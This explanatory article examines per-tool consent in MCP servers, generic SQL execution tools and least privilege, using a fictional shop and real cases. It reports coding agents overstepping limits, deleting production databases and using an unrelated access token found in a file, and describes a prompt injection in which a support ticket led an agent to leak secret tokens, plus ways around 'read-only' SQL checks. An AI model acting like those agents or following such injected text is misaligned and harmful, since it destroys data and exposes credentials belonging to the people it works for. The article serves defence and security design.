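# General-purpose execution tools in MCP servers and the limits of per-tool consent

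## How an agent gets permission to use a tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that lets AI applications find and call tools offered by separate programs. A language model only produces text. An agent is an application that lets the model call a tool, read the result and call more tools until it finishes a task. MCP is a common way to connect an agent to a database, a mailbox or a company's internal systems. The first version dates from November 2024 and the current one from 28 July 2026. The main software kits for building MCP programs get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the release post from Model Context Protocol (2026).

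An agent can do damage with its tools, so the application normally asks the user for permission before a tool runs. The user usually approves each tool by name, and the application may save the answer. That approval limits the agent much more when the tool only returns the status of an order than when it runs any database command the model writes.

### Host, client and server

The host is the AI application the user works in. It runs the model and shows the permission prompts. The server is the program that offers tools and carries out calls to them. The host connects to each server through a separate client, a component it creates for that server alone. In the example from Model Context Protocol (2026), the host is the code editor Visual Studio Code. It creates one client for a server that the error-tracking company Sentry runs on its own platform, and another for a server on the user's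 machine that works with local files.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing consent requirements and security policy. The full conversation also stays with the host, and a server receives only the information it needs. A server therefore cannot compare a request with what the user wanted. The host can in principle, but its only information about the call is the tool's name, description and arguments (the values the model supplies). It cannot see the database or account behind the server.

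### One call, step by step

An online shop might keep its orders, its customers' support tickets and a set of secret tokens in one database. The shop's software uses the tokens to sign in to outside services such as its payment provider. An employee might answer customers using an agent that accesses the database through an MCP server.

The client first sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server answers with a definition of each tool, and one of them might look like this:

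```json
{
  "name": "get_order",
  "description": "Return one order by its number",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "order_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["order_id"]
  }
}
```

The host gathers the definitions from all its servers into one list and gives that list to the model. The employee now asks where order 1042 has got to. The model picks `get_order` and fills in the order number, and the host intercepts the call before it goes anywhere. If there is a permission prompt, it appears at this point. Once the employee agrees, the client sends a `tools/call` request (shown here without the block of version and client details that every request carries):

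```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_order",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "1042" }
  }
}
```

The server looks up the order and returns the result, the host adds it to the conversation, and the model carries on from there.

A `tools/call` request contains the tool's name, the arguments, the protocol version, the client's capabilities and normally the client's identity. None of these fields records whether a person approved the call, so the server cannot distinguish from the request a call that the employee read and approved from one that the host allowed automatically.

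### What the specification requires of the host

The specification takes the meanings of its capitalised words from the internet standard RFC 2119. MUST marks an absolute requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason. Most of the wording on consent uses SHOULD. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), there SHOULD always be a human in the loop who can deny tool invocations, and clients SHOULD show the tool's inputs to the user before calling the server, to guard against malicious or accidental data leaks. Hosts can choose how to ask the user, since "the protocol itself does not mandate any specific user interaction model". The sentences on the human in the loop and on user interaction are unchanged from the version published twenty months earlier (Model Context Protocol, 2024).

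The draft overview of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But this "must" is in lower case, and the same page states that key words are binding only when they are in capitals. A host that runs every tool call without asking the user therefore goes against strong advice but does not break a capitalised requirement on consent. The page also states that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level.

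Requirements are firmer for servers, which MUST validate all tool inputs and implement proper access controls. For `get_order`, validation clearly means checking that the input is an order number. Its meaning is much less clear for a tool that takes a whole database command, since nearly any well-formed command is a valid input.

"Explicit consent" also does not specify what the user consents to. The Model Context Protocol guide to server concepts lists approval dialogs for individual tool executions and settings that pre-approve certain safe operations among the controls a host might offer. A dialog for a single execution gives per-call consent, which is permission for one call with its particular arguments. Per-tool consent is tied to the tool's name and covers any arguments the model later passes to it. The same dialog can offer both. In a pattern from Cloudscape Design System, a set of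 interface guidelines from Amazon Web Services, the user sees the tool's name when the agent first needs it and chooses how far the permission extends. If the user chooses "Allow for this chat", the tool runs automatically for the rest of the session. An employee who picks that option while the agent is looking up order 1042 also approves lookups of every other order in that session.

A server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, and a host may use these labels, called tool annotations, to decide which calls need confirmation (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server can also interrupt a call to request confirmation, and since the July release it no longer needs a constantly open connection to do so.

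Per-tool consent makes sense if a tool does one thing, and the guide to server concepts describes tools that way, with each performing a single operation with clearly defined inputs and outputs. Approving a tool by name is then roughly the same as approving the operation. But one of the samples on the specification's tools page is `execute_sql`, which takes a region and a query and runs the query on Google's Spanner database. (SQL is the standard language for reading and changing databases.) Running a query is also a single operation in a sense, but the user can't tell from the tool's name what the query will do.

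### Installing a server, approving a tool, handing over a credential

Before the employee's first question gets an answer, someone at the shop has granted three separate things, and users easily take one for another.

A user who installs a server gives permission to run a program on their own computer, if the server is local, or to connect to one on someone else's machines, if it is remote. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance warns that a local server has the same privileges as the client. It therefore requires clients that offer one-click installation of local servers to show the exact startup command, untruncated, and get the user's explicit approval before running it. It also recommends running the server in a sandbox, an environment that restricts access to files and the network. This first permission covers the server's own code, which can do harm as soon as it starts. Prompts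 about tools don't protect against a malicious local server, because it can act before the model calls it.

Approving a tool lets the model call it, and from then on the host passes those calls to the server. If an employee denies the agent a refund tool, the agent cannot issue refunds through that tool, but the server can still issue them itself.

A server's power over a database comes from its credential, which is the key, token or account it uses to act on the database. Authorization is optional in MCP, and how it works depends on the kind of server. Under MCP's draft authorization rules, a local server that communicates through standard input and output should take its credentials from its environment, which in practice often means that someone has pasted them into a configuration file. Remote servers should use OAuth, a standard in which the user signs in and the client receives an access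 token. The token's scopes, which are named permissions, limit what its holder may do. A remote server may also have another credential, its own account on the database, which the user never sees.

The security guidance recommends starting with a few scopes and adding more as needed. When a call needs more than the token allows, the server refuses it and names the missing scope, and the client takes the user through authorization again. The draft rules let the required scopes depend on the request's arguments, so a server could in principle require more authority for one query than for another. However, if the server's first challenge names no scope, the client requests every scope the server lists, because a general-purpose client knows too little about the service to choose. That list is supposed to be minimal, but the guidance counts publishing all possible scopes there among the common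 mistakes, so a shop can end up with a very broad token that nobody deliberately chose.

An agent can act through a tool only if the host allows the call and the credential permits the action. Approving a tool does not expand the credential's permissions. The prompt also stays the same when those permissions are reduced, so a dialog that shows only the name `execute_sql` looks identical whether the account behind it can read a single table or delete the whole database.

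### The reach of an approval

To find out what per-tool consent has granted, one has to add up what every possible argument could do. Let *P* be the set of all effects that the credential permits, counting reads as well as changes. Let *A(t)* be the set of arguments that the server accepts for a tool *t*, and *E(t, a)* the effects that a call with argument *a* would have if the credential allowed everything. The reach of an approval is then the union

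*R(t)* = ⋃ { *E(t, a)* ∩ *P* : *a* ∈ *A(t)* }

Per-call consent grants only one member of this union, the effects of the call shown on the screen, while per-tool consent grants all of it. *R(t)* cannot be larger than *P*. A tool is generic when *R(t)* approaches *P*, so that approving it amounts to letting the agent use the credential as it likes. A narrow tool performs one fixed operation and takes only the values that operation needs, and its reach normally stays well inside *P*.

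The definition suggests two ways to limit an approval. A developer can restrict the arguments a tool accepts, or whoever sets up the server can give the server a weaker credential. The definition doesn't provide a way to measure how generic a tool is, because some effects matter more than others, so intermediate cases take judgement. A tool that could reach everything in the shop's database except the tokens would be almost generic by a count of tables, but far less dangerous than one that could reach the tokens too.

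The tool's schema is little help in telling the two kinds apart. `get_order` takes a string and so does `execute_sql`, and a call to the second can look quite as innocent:

```json
{
  "name": "execute_sql",
  "arguments": { "query": "SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = 1042" }
}
```

Suppose the shop's server holds an account that can read and change everything in the database. The server's developer could offer three narrow tools or one generic tool.

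| Tool | What the model supplies | Reach of an approval |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order` | an order number | reading any order |
| `list_tickets` | nothing | reading any support ticket |
| `refund_order` | an order number | refunding any order |
| `execute_sql` | a SQL query | reading, changing or deleting any order, ticket or token |

If the host lets the employee set each tool to allow, ask or deny, the three narrow tools give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible combinations of settings, while the generic tool gives only 3. The employee would probably allow `get_order` and `list_tickets`, which the agent needs all day, and have the host ask about `refund_order`, which costs money. No setting of `execute_sql` reproduces that choice. "Allow" lets the agent issue refunds without asking, "ask" requires approval for every lookup, and "deny" blocks both lookups and refunds.

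The number of settings matters less than what the tools can access. A developer could offer `execute_sql` under three different names and get 27 settings without making anyone safer. None of the three narrow tools can access the secret tokens, so the agent cannot reach them even when all three tools are set to "allow". Setting `execute_sql` to "allow" is enough to give the agent access to them.

Narrow tools can still do harm. If `refund_order` is set to "allow", the agent can refund every order the shop has ever taken, one call at a time. Setting a generic tool to "ask" lets the employee accept one query and reject the next, but they have to read SQL correctly each time the agent wants to look something up. The prompt for `refund_order` is easier to judge because it shows an order number, which anyone can check against the customer's message.

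### Least privilege and the confused deputy

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for systems that several people share. Under one of them, least privilege, every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The paper's main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. The principle therefore applies even without an attacker, such as when an agent misunderstands a request and writes a bad query.

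Their paper opens with an example close to the shop's. An airline might let a reservation agent make and cancel reservations for people whose names the agent can supply, but not want the agent to print the full passenger list. `get_order` sets a similar limit, since the model has to supply an order number and gets one order back. If order numbers are sequential, the limit is weak because the model can try them all. Saltzer and Schroeder also describe the "protected subsystem", a collection of programs with exclusive direct access to some data, which other programs can use only through specified entry points. A server with narrow tools works much like this, but a server with `execute_sql` has an entry point that allows almost any operation on the data.

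Another of the eight principles, complete mediation, requires a check of authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority might have changed in the meantime. A remembered tool approval has a further weakness because the request also changes. The employee approved one query, and the host applies that approval to the next one.

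Least privilege concerns how much authority a program has, but a program can also go wrong by using its authority on behalf of the wrong person. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, which translates programs into executable form, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write in its home directory so that it could save statistics on its own use, but that directory also held the company's billing file. When one user named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing information.

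Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence for the directory, and could not indicate which one it was using for which file. The code that wrote the output was correct until somebody added the licence. A SQL tool can fail in the same way. The code that passes a query to the database may be correct, but a problem arises when the account it uses can also read the tokens.

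The remedy Hardy favoured was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. A user who has no right to the billing file has no such reference to hand over. Ordinary MCP arguments resemble the compiler's file names instead. They are plain values to which the server applies its own credential. The specification's tools page is alert to this where it discusses handles, the identifiers that a server issues so that later calls can refer back to, say, a shopping basket. For a server that authenticates its callers, a handle "is a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's authorization on every call. (MCP's security guidance uses "confused deputy" for a narrower fault in OAuth, in which a server that relays requests to another service lets an attacker obtain access without the user's consent.)

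With an agent, it is harder to say on whose behalf the program acts. The Tymshare user typed the file name, but an agent's model composes its calls from everything in the conversation, including text written by strangers. Prompt injection is text in the model's input data that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. In the shop, the obvious route for an injection is a support ticket, because any customer can file one and the model reads its contents through `list_tickets`. If the model follows an instruction in a ticket, the resulting call runs with the shop's credential, and a host that relies on per-tool consent checks only whether the employee has approved the tool.

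If the two narrow tools that read orders and tickets are set to "allow" and the refund tool is set to "ask", a hostile ticket could get the agent to read other customers' orders and tickets without a permission dialog. An attempted refund would bring up a dialog, and the employee would have a fair chance of noticing the wrong order number. If `execute_sql` is set to "allow", the same ticket could get the agent to run any query that the shop's account permits, including one that reads the secret tokens, without a dialog.

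## Supabase: one SQL tool with full database rights

Supabase hosts databases for app developers, and its MCP server offers an `execute_sql` tool that runs whatever SQL the model writes. In July 2025, a security team called General Analysis showed that a customer's support ticket could turn this tool against the developer using it. The demonstration closely resembles the example of the shop with support tickets and secret tokens. The team used a test project, so no real customer lost data.

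### The demonstration

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) summarised the demonstration in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. The developer had connected Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to the Supabase server. The agent reached the database through `service_role`, a database role with elevated rights. One table held customer messages, and another, `integration_tokens`, held private tokens. An attacker had filed a ticket containing instructions addressed to the agent.

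The developer asked the agent only to list the latest support tickets. To do this, the agent had to read the customers' messages, which brought the attacker's text into the conversation. The model followed the instructions in that text. It read the token table and added the contents to the ticket as a new message, where the attacker could read them.

General Analysis had turned on row-level security, a feature of the Postgres database that Supabase runs. A developer attaches a policy to a table, and the database filters every query by that policy, for example to return only a signed-in customer's own rows. This didn't help here because the policies do not apply to `service_role`. Supabase later objected to the claim that MCP "bypasses" row-level security, since the database still enforces the policies and the server was simply working at a higher privilege. That is correct, but the distinction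 does not protect the developer. A policy could stop the customer from reading the token table directly, but here the customer's support ticket led the developer's agent to run the query with the developer's authority, much as a file name led Hardy's compiler to misuse its own.

### What the developer would have seen

Suppose the agent made three calls to `execute_sql`: one to read the tickets, one to read the tokens and one to write the new message. The first call does what the developer asked for, so the developer has good reason to approve it. If the developer then approves the tool by name, the other two calls run without a dialog, as they would in the shop.

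With per-call consent, the developer would have had a real chance to stop the query. The second dialog would show that it names `integration_tokens`, a table unrelated to a request for tickets. The dialog would not show what prompted the query, because that is in the result of the previous call. The developer would also have to read carefully, and Supabase itself warns that users tire of approving calls and that part of a call may be off screen when the dialog appears.

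Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent, Claude Code, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This was a test environment, and people may take more care with their own database. Still, so few refusals of an obvious danger suggest that many developers would also have approved a short query on an unfamiliar table.

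### Three conditions in one tool

Willison calls the combination behind this attack the "lethal trifecta". An agent is at risk when it has access to private data, reads content that an attacker may have written, and can send data out. Most attacks of this kind on MCP had relied on users combining several servers. The Supabase server creates all three conditions by itself, as GitHub's had earlier.

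`execute_sql` can read the tokens, read the attacker's ticket and write to a table the attacker can see, so approving this one tool meets all three conditions. If writing had required a separate tool, the developer could have kept that tool on "ask", like the shop's refund tool.

In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection on his blog, Willison argues that the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three conditions. The ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove, because the agent stays useful without it. In the demonstration the data left through a database write, so a read-only connection would have blocked that route. But Willison described the risk as enormous even with a read-only server. A read-only agent can still read the token table, and if the host also offers a tool that sends email or opens web addresses, the tokens can leave that way. A developer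 who has configured the Supabase server carefully can therefore undo the benefit by installing a second server with such a tool.

### Supabase's answer

A Supabase engineer replied on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that the company had made three changes a few weeks earlier. Its documentation now encouraged read-only use, and the server wrapped query results in text that discouraged the model from following instructions inside the data. Supabase had also written automated tests to confirm that weaker models, which are generally easier to fool, did not fall for the attack. The engineer reported that attacks succeeded much less often, even with Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, and that the ones General Analysis described had stopped working.

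The engineer called these changes mitigations and said prompt injection was generally unsolved. The engineer also complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's disclosure process or answered its messages. Several readers were unconvinced by the wrapping. One compared it to cleaning up a stranger's JavaScript and then running it with full trust. The comparison is fair because the model receives both the warning and the injected instruction as text, and nothing outside the model forces it to follow the warning. The same reader suggested giving the tickets to one model context and the SQL tool to another, with ordinary code checking what passes between them. Cursor users could not do this because Cursor had only one context.

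By September the company's public position had moved closer to its critics'. In a section of *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) headed "Where We Got It Wrong", Supabase says that the wrapping and its experiments with models that detect dangerous content had reduced the risk without eliminating it. Defence in depth means using several protections so that the failure of one is not enough for an attack to succeed, and the post lists input validation, output sanitisation, context isolation and least privilege as possible layers. Supabase also advises users to keep manual approval on, beware of "Always Approve", switch off groups of tools they don't need and log every query. For companies that run their own model, it suggests CaMeL, a design that separates the model that reads untrusted data from the one that decides which tools to call.

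Supabase's main advice, however, was "Never connect AI agents directly to production data". A production database is the live one that customers depend on. Supabase wanted agents to work on development copies or anonymised data, where a successful injection would expose little of value. But the same post describes many of Supabase's users as "vibe coders", people who build software mostly by instructing a model, and reports that they develop directly on production databases. These users would have to set up a second database to follow the advice, and they have no security team to insist on it.

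Supabase also stated that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP. This is mildly reassuring, but the theft in the demonstration consists of valid queries from an authorised account, so a customer who was not looking for it could easily miss it.

The post restates Willison's three conditions in "technical terms" as access to sensitive data, autonomous tool calls and a model that interprets natural-language instructions. This version omits untrusted content and a way to send data out. Nearly every useful agent meets the restated conditions, so they do not help a developer decide what to remove.

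### The current defaults

When Willison wrote about the demonstration, the sample configuration in Supabase's documentation was read-only and limited to one project. The current sample has neither restriction unless the developer selects those options.

| Setting | What it does | If the developer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `read_only` | runs SQL as a database user that can only read, and disables many tools that make changes | the agent can write |
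| `project_ref` | limits the server to one project | the agent can access every project in the account |
| `features` | selects which groups of tools the server offers | nearly every group is on, including the one with `execute_sql` |

The server's README has the same gap. Supabase recommends the first two settings "by default", but the basic configuration it gives is a web address that includes neither. A developer who copies this configuration gets a server that can write to every project.

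Denying `execute_sql` in the host no longer stops an agent from running SQL either. The server's separate tool for changing a database's structure, `apply_migration`, also takes SQL. The server now offers notebooks too, which are saved collections of queries. An agent can create a notebook and run up to 50 query cells in it, even if the developer has disabled the whole group of database tools. Read-only queries run without a confirmation from the server. To keep the agent away from the token table by refusing tools, a developer would need to know that all of these tools run SQL.

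Supabase's server can now request confirmation before it runs SQL that it classifies as destructive, if the host supports such requests. However, reading a table of tokens and adding a message to a ticket are not destructive. Supabase has also delivered some of the finer permissions that the engineer promised in 2025. Developers can limit a manually created access token to one project and the permissions that the chosen tools need, but they must still grant a manually registered OAuth application write access to all available scopes.

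In May 2026 Supabase still told users not to connect the server to production. Its current documentation permits this when a task "requires production evidence", provided the connection is read-only and limited to one project, and the query is as narrow as possible. In *Operate with confidence*, Eubank, Fletcher and colleagues (October 2026) announced ready-made prompts for a coding agent to check a production project for errors, security issues and slow queries on a schedule.

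Because nobody is present to approve calls during a scheduled check, Supabase tells users to approve in advance only the read-only, project-scoped tools that the check needs. This per-tool consent is tolerable because the tools use a weaker credential. The agent can still read private data, and it may well read text from strangers, since logs often record what visitors send to an app. Its safety then depends on whether the host also gives it a way to send data out.

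### Whether newer models have solved the problem

The demonstration is more than a year old, and models have since become much harder to fool. If a current model ignored every hostile ticket, the reach of `execute_sql` would matter less. The best evidence for this view is a July 2026 evaluation by Trajectory Labs, an outside company commissioned by Anthropic.

Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which the agent reads content containing hostile instructions, and ran each one ten times. Outside a test, a successful attack would have caused serious harm, such as a leak of sensitive data, financial fraud or credential phishing. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5 running in Claude Code's auto mode.

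In auto mode, a classifier replaces permission prompts. It reviews each tool call and blocks those that look destructive or out of line with what the user asked for, while other detectors scan tool results for hostile instructions. The evaluation therefore tested the model and these safeguards together. Trajectory Labs also ran Anthropic's latest models in a mode that skips permission checks, and on average 0.09% of attacks succeeded. Most of the resistance in these scenarios seems to come from the models themselves.

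This is a strong result, but zero successes do not imply a success rate of zero. After *n* independent trials without a success, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3/*n*, or 0.4% for 720 trials. But ten runs of the same scenario are not independent, and counting each scenario once raises the limit to about 4%. Both figures assume that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to the newer models. A real attacker could keep trying variations against the victim's model.

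The scenarios also differ from the one at Supabase. Trajectory Labs gave the agents MCP tools that control a Chrome browser. Anthropic reports separate results for tasks with text output and tasks with screenshots, but none for database tools. The result probably carries over to some extent, because there is no obvious reason why a model that resists instructions in a hostile web page would follow instructions in a hostile ticket.

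It carries over less well to other models. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with an automatic reviewer and 19.03% without one. (OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.) Supabase's server accepts connections from many hosts, so its developers cannot assume that a host is using one of the three models that passed.

According to Anthropic's announcement, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with 1,053 testers. In a separate pilot, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 7% of these attacks even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic says the attacks were designed to find the classifier's weaknesses, so the miss rate should be lower in ordinary use.

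Willison responded the day after the announcement. He agreed that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the result on prompt injection. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious package if a project's own instructions required it. A year earlier, he had argued that 99% is a failing grade in application security because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. He planned to find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

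His doubts soon gained some support. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that got Claude Opus 5 to run harmful code in a reported 80% of attempts. The agent ran the code because it failed to recognise what the code would do. It never followed hostile instructions, so a reader pointed out, and Willison agreed, that this was not a classic prompt injection. The attack therefore does not contradict the Trajectory Labs result, but it shows that an agent can resist injected instructions and still do what an attacker wants.

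The ticket from 2025 would very likely fail against a current Claude model in Claude Code. A developer who relies on that accepts a small, uncertain chance of losing everything the credential can reach. Read-only access or an account with fewer privileges limits the loss whichever model the host runs.

### A deletion without an attacker

An agent can also do great damage when nobody is trying to deceive it. In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume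 at Railway, the company that hosted the database, using an access token it had found in a file unrelated to the task.

The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had records of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data.

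The agent sent its request directly to Railway's API, as Railway's head of solutions confirms (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), so MCP was not involved. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not realise that it could also delete volumes. He blames Railway for offering no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but Railway's process for creating them did not make the choice obvious. Both agree that the token had far more power than its purpose required.

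Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own MCP server as a safer option for agents. It has a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens, and users choose which projects it can access. His conclusion that an agent cannot "go rogue" there is too strong, because an agent can still misuse a fixed tool on a project it has permission to change. A safer server also would not have protected PocketOS as long as the agent could run commands on a machine where a file contained a powerful token. Approving a tool that runs arbitrary commands also allows whatever the agent can do with any credential it finds.

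Railway now delays deletions made through its API by 48 hours, and the customer can undo them until then. This repair does not depend on consent, so it would also help if a person had approved a deletion by mistake.

A less well documented case involves Claude Opus 5, one of the models that Trajectory Labs tested. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records a developer's report that the model wiped a live Supabase database in July while repairing a personal project. The agent ran a command meant for a disposable database but gave it the live database's address, and the command deleted all 22 tables. The developer had granted the agent access to production, and later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

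## Narrower SQL servers: read-only modes, database roles and fixed queries

To answer customers, the shop's agent has to read orders and support tickets and sometimes issue a refund, but it never needs the secret tokens. When `execute_sql` runs on a database account with full access, one approval covers the tokens too, which is how the agent in the Supabase demonstration leaked them. The shop's developer can narrow the tool by having the server inspect each query, giving the server a database account with fewer privileges, setting permissions for individual operations in the database engine, or replacing free SQL with a few fixed queries.

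The MCP specification lets developers decide which queries a server may run and what rights the server has in the database. VMware likewise describes the specification as a foundation to which developers add their own limits.

### Checking the text of a query

The quickest option is to keep the powerful account and have the server reject any query that appears to change data. Some servers search the text for words such as `DELETE` and `UPDATE`. Others check the statement type and accept only `SELECT`, the SQL command for reading. *AgentNLQ* (2026) describes a research agent that turns questions into SQL and blocks nine kinds of statement in case the model writes one.

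A check like this catches honest mistakes. A model that wrongly decides to clear out old orders will probably write an ordinary deletion, and the server will reject it. The check is far less reliable against a query designed to get through, because SQL offers many ways to write the same operation. A `SELECT` can also call functions, and as AI2SQL's *Your "Read-Only" Database MCP Probably Isn't* points out, some functions do more than read tables. One returns the contents of a file on the database server. The shop's database might also have a function that marks an order as refunded. A `SELECT` that calls it contains no forbidden word, but running it issues a refund.

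A stricter server can parse the query and permit only functions on a list, but this check is easy to get wrong. AI2SQL mentions a popular Postgres server that checked only the outermost function calls against its list, a flaw that became public in mid-2026. The news site Forkast advises operators of another widely used server, Postgres MCP Pro, not to rely on its restricted mode for protection against SQL written by an agent.

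Hildebrand (2026) reports in *How to Hack "Read-Only" SQL MCP Servers Online (Fast)* examining 19 SQL servers advertised as read-only and finding vulnerabilities in 18 of them, each within 30 minutes. The talk gives the example of a customer service chatbot that a stranger could use to change product prices or other users' passwords.

Hildebrand had published a series of posts in July on 14 vulnerable servers. According to Vivek (2026), in *MCP Servers for SQL*, the failures in that series were of three kinds:

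- The server blocked the obvious words for changing data but missed a command that can change a database user's password.
- The server accepted several statements in one call, or a read with a change attached to it.
- The server pasted a tool's arguments straight into the text of a query, so that a value could become part of the command. This is SQL injection, one of the oldest flaws in web software.

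In at least one case on Postgres, Hildebrand used a chain of such failures to run code on the machine hosting the database. The affected products included MariaDB's official server, whose GitHub README (*MCP MariaDB Server*) promises "safe, read-only SQL queries".

Other researchers found the same kinds of flaw elsewhere. Sawicki reports in *CVE-2026-48774* that the `run_sql_readonly` tool in ProxySQL, a proxy between applications and MySQL databases, checked each query against a weak list of forbidden terms and then sent the original text over a connection that accepted several statements at once. A caller could therefore follow a read with a statement that changed the database. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* describes a database server from the developer executeautomation that decided whether a query was a read by looking at how it began.

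Hildebrand chose the 19 servers, so the failure rate may not hold for all SQL servers. The result also covers only the servers' own checks. Even on a vulnerable server, a chatbot cannot change prices if its database account lacks permission to do so. Still, a developer who has written a text check has little reason to think that it would have been the one in 19 that worked. The shop's employee cannot tell from the prompt whether the check works, because the prompt shows a reassuring name such as `run_sql_readonly` either way.

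With a text check, the shop therefore can't be sure how much it allows by approving the tool. At best, the agent can read everything in the database, including tokens, and at worst it can still do everything the account can do.

### Read-only transactions

The developer can instead rely on the database to detect and block changes. Postgres can run a transaction, which is a group of statements treated as one unit, in read-only mode. It then rejects changes to the shop's tables, including those made inside a function, so the `SELECT` that issues a refund would fail.

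Anthropic, the company that created MCP, built a reference server for Postgres that ran each of the model's queries inside a read-only transaction. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) showed how to bypass this restriction. The database driver accepted several statements in one piece of text, and the server passed on whatever the model had written, so the text could end the read-only transaction and then run further statements outside it. Postgres enforced the rule correctly for as long as the transaction was open.

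The repair is small. The corrected server runs every query as a prepared statement, which the database parses before running and which can contain only one SQL statement. It also discards the database connection after each call. A researcher reported the flaw eight days after the server's first release in November 2024. Anthropic corrected its code in May 2025 and archived the project on the same day, but never published the corrected package. In August 2025 people were still downloading the flawed version about 21,000 times a week.

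With the repaired design, the shop's agent can no longer delete an order or issue a refund through `execute_sql`, but it can still read the token table. Read-only mode prevents changes to the database, not the damage someone could do at the payment provider with a stolen token. The shop also needs another tool for refunds, the only legitimate change the agent made.

### Accounts and views

The reads stop only when the account behind the server loses the right to make them. In Postgres, an account is a role, and an administrator grants it permissions table by table. The shop needs two statements to create a role for the agent:

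```sql
CREATE ROLE support_reader LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON orders, tickets TO support_reader;
```

The server now signs in as `support_reader`. If the model queries the token table, the database returns an error, however the query is phrased. In the formula for the reach of an approval, the weaker account shrinks *P*, whereas a text check is meant to shrink *A(t)*. The smaller *P* applies to every tool that uses the account, including any that the employee forgot to deny. `execute_sql` is still a generic tool because approving it allows everything the account can do, but the account can now do much less.

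Datadog Security Labs recommends a restricted account in any case, and Vivek calls a role with only `SELECT` permissions the only layer that fails safe. Vivek slightly overstates the protection by writing that such a role cannot change data, whatever SQL it receives. By default, Postgres lets every role run a newly created function, and a developer can define a function to run with its owner's rights. If the shop's refund function is defined this way, `support_reader` can use it as a confused deputy, issuing refunds with a `SELECT` until the administrator revokes the default permission to run it.

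Datadog Security Labs found another gap that a restricted role does not close. Servers often keep database connections open and reuse them, so a setting changed in one call can affect the next. One caller could make other people's queries fail this way. Discarding the connection after each call prevents that. Flaws in the database engine can also undermine a role, and The Hacker News' *Researcher Demonstrates Database RCE Exploits Affecting PostgreSQL, MySQL and Oracle* (2026) covers recent ones that allow code execution on the machine running the database.

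The role can still read every column of the orders table, including the customers' addresses. A view narrows this further. It is a stored query that other users can read like a table:

```sql
CREATE VIEW order_status AS
  SELECT id, status, shipped_on FROM orders;
REVOKE SELECT ON orders FROM support_reader;
GRANT SELECT ON order_status TO support_reader;
```

The agent can now look up the progress of order 1042 but not the buyer's address. It can also answer questions that nobody has written a tool for, such as how many orders are late or what shipped on Tuesday. A hostile ticket could still get the agent to read other customers' tickets, which may contain addresses, but the agent couldn't copy what it read into a ticket because its database role has no write access.

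Google's database service, Cloud SQL, limits queries through both a read-only tool and database privileges. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes `execute_sql`, which runs any valid SQL statement, and Google also offers `execute_sql_readonly` for reads. Both tools run with the privileges of the signed-in database user. Because `execute_sql` is annotated as destructive and `execute_sql_readonly` as read-only, a host can allow lookups and ask about everything else, which it cannot do with a single SQL tool.

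But the annotations describe the tool and don't reflect the permissions of whoever has signed in. `execute_sql` is labelled "destructive", yet it cannot read the tokens if the agent signs in as a user with rights only to `order_status` and `tickets`. That makes it safer for the tokens than `execute_sql_readonly`, which can read them if the shop's owner signs in as an administrator.

The reference's schema for the read-only tool lists two optional arguments that could loosen the limit, one for another database user and one for the stored secret that holds that user's password. Google Cloud notes that automatic sign-in overrides the user field. An administrator should confirm that automatic sign-in is in force, since otherwise the model might choose the credential as well as the query.

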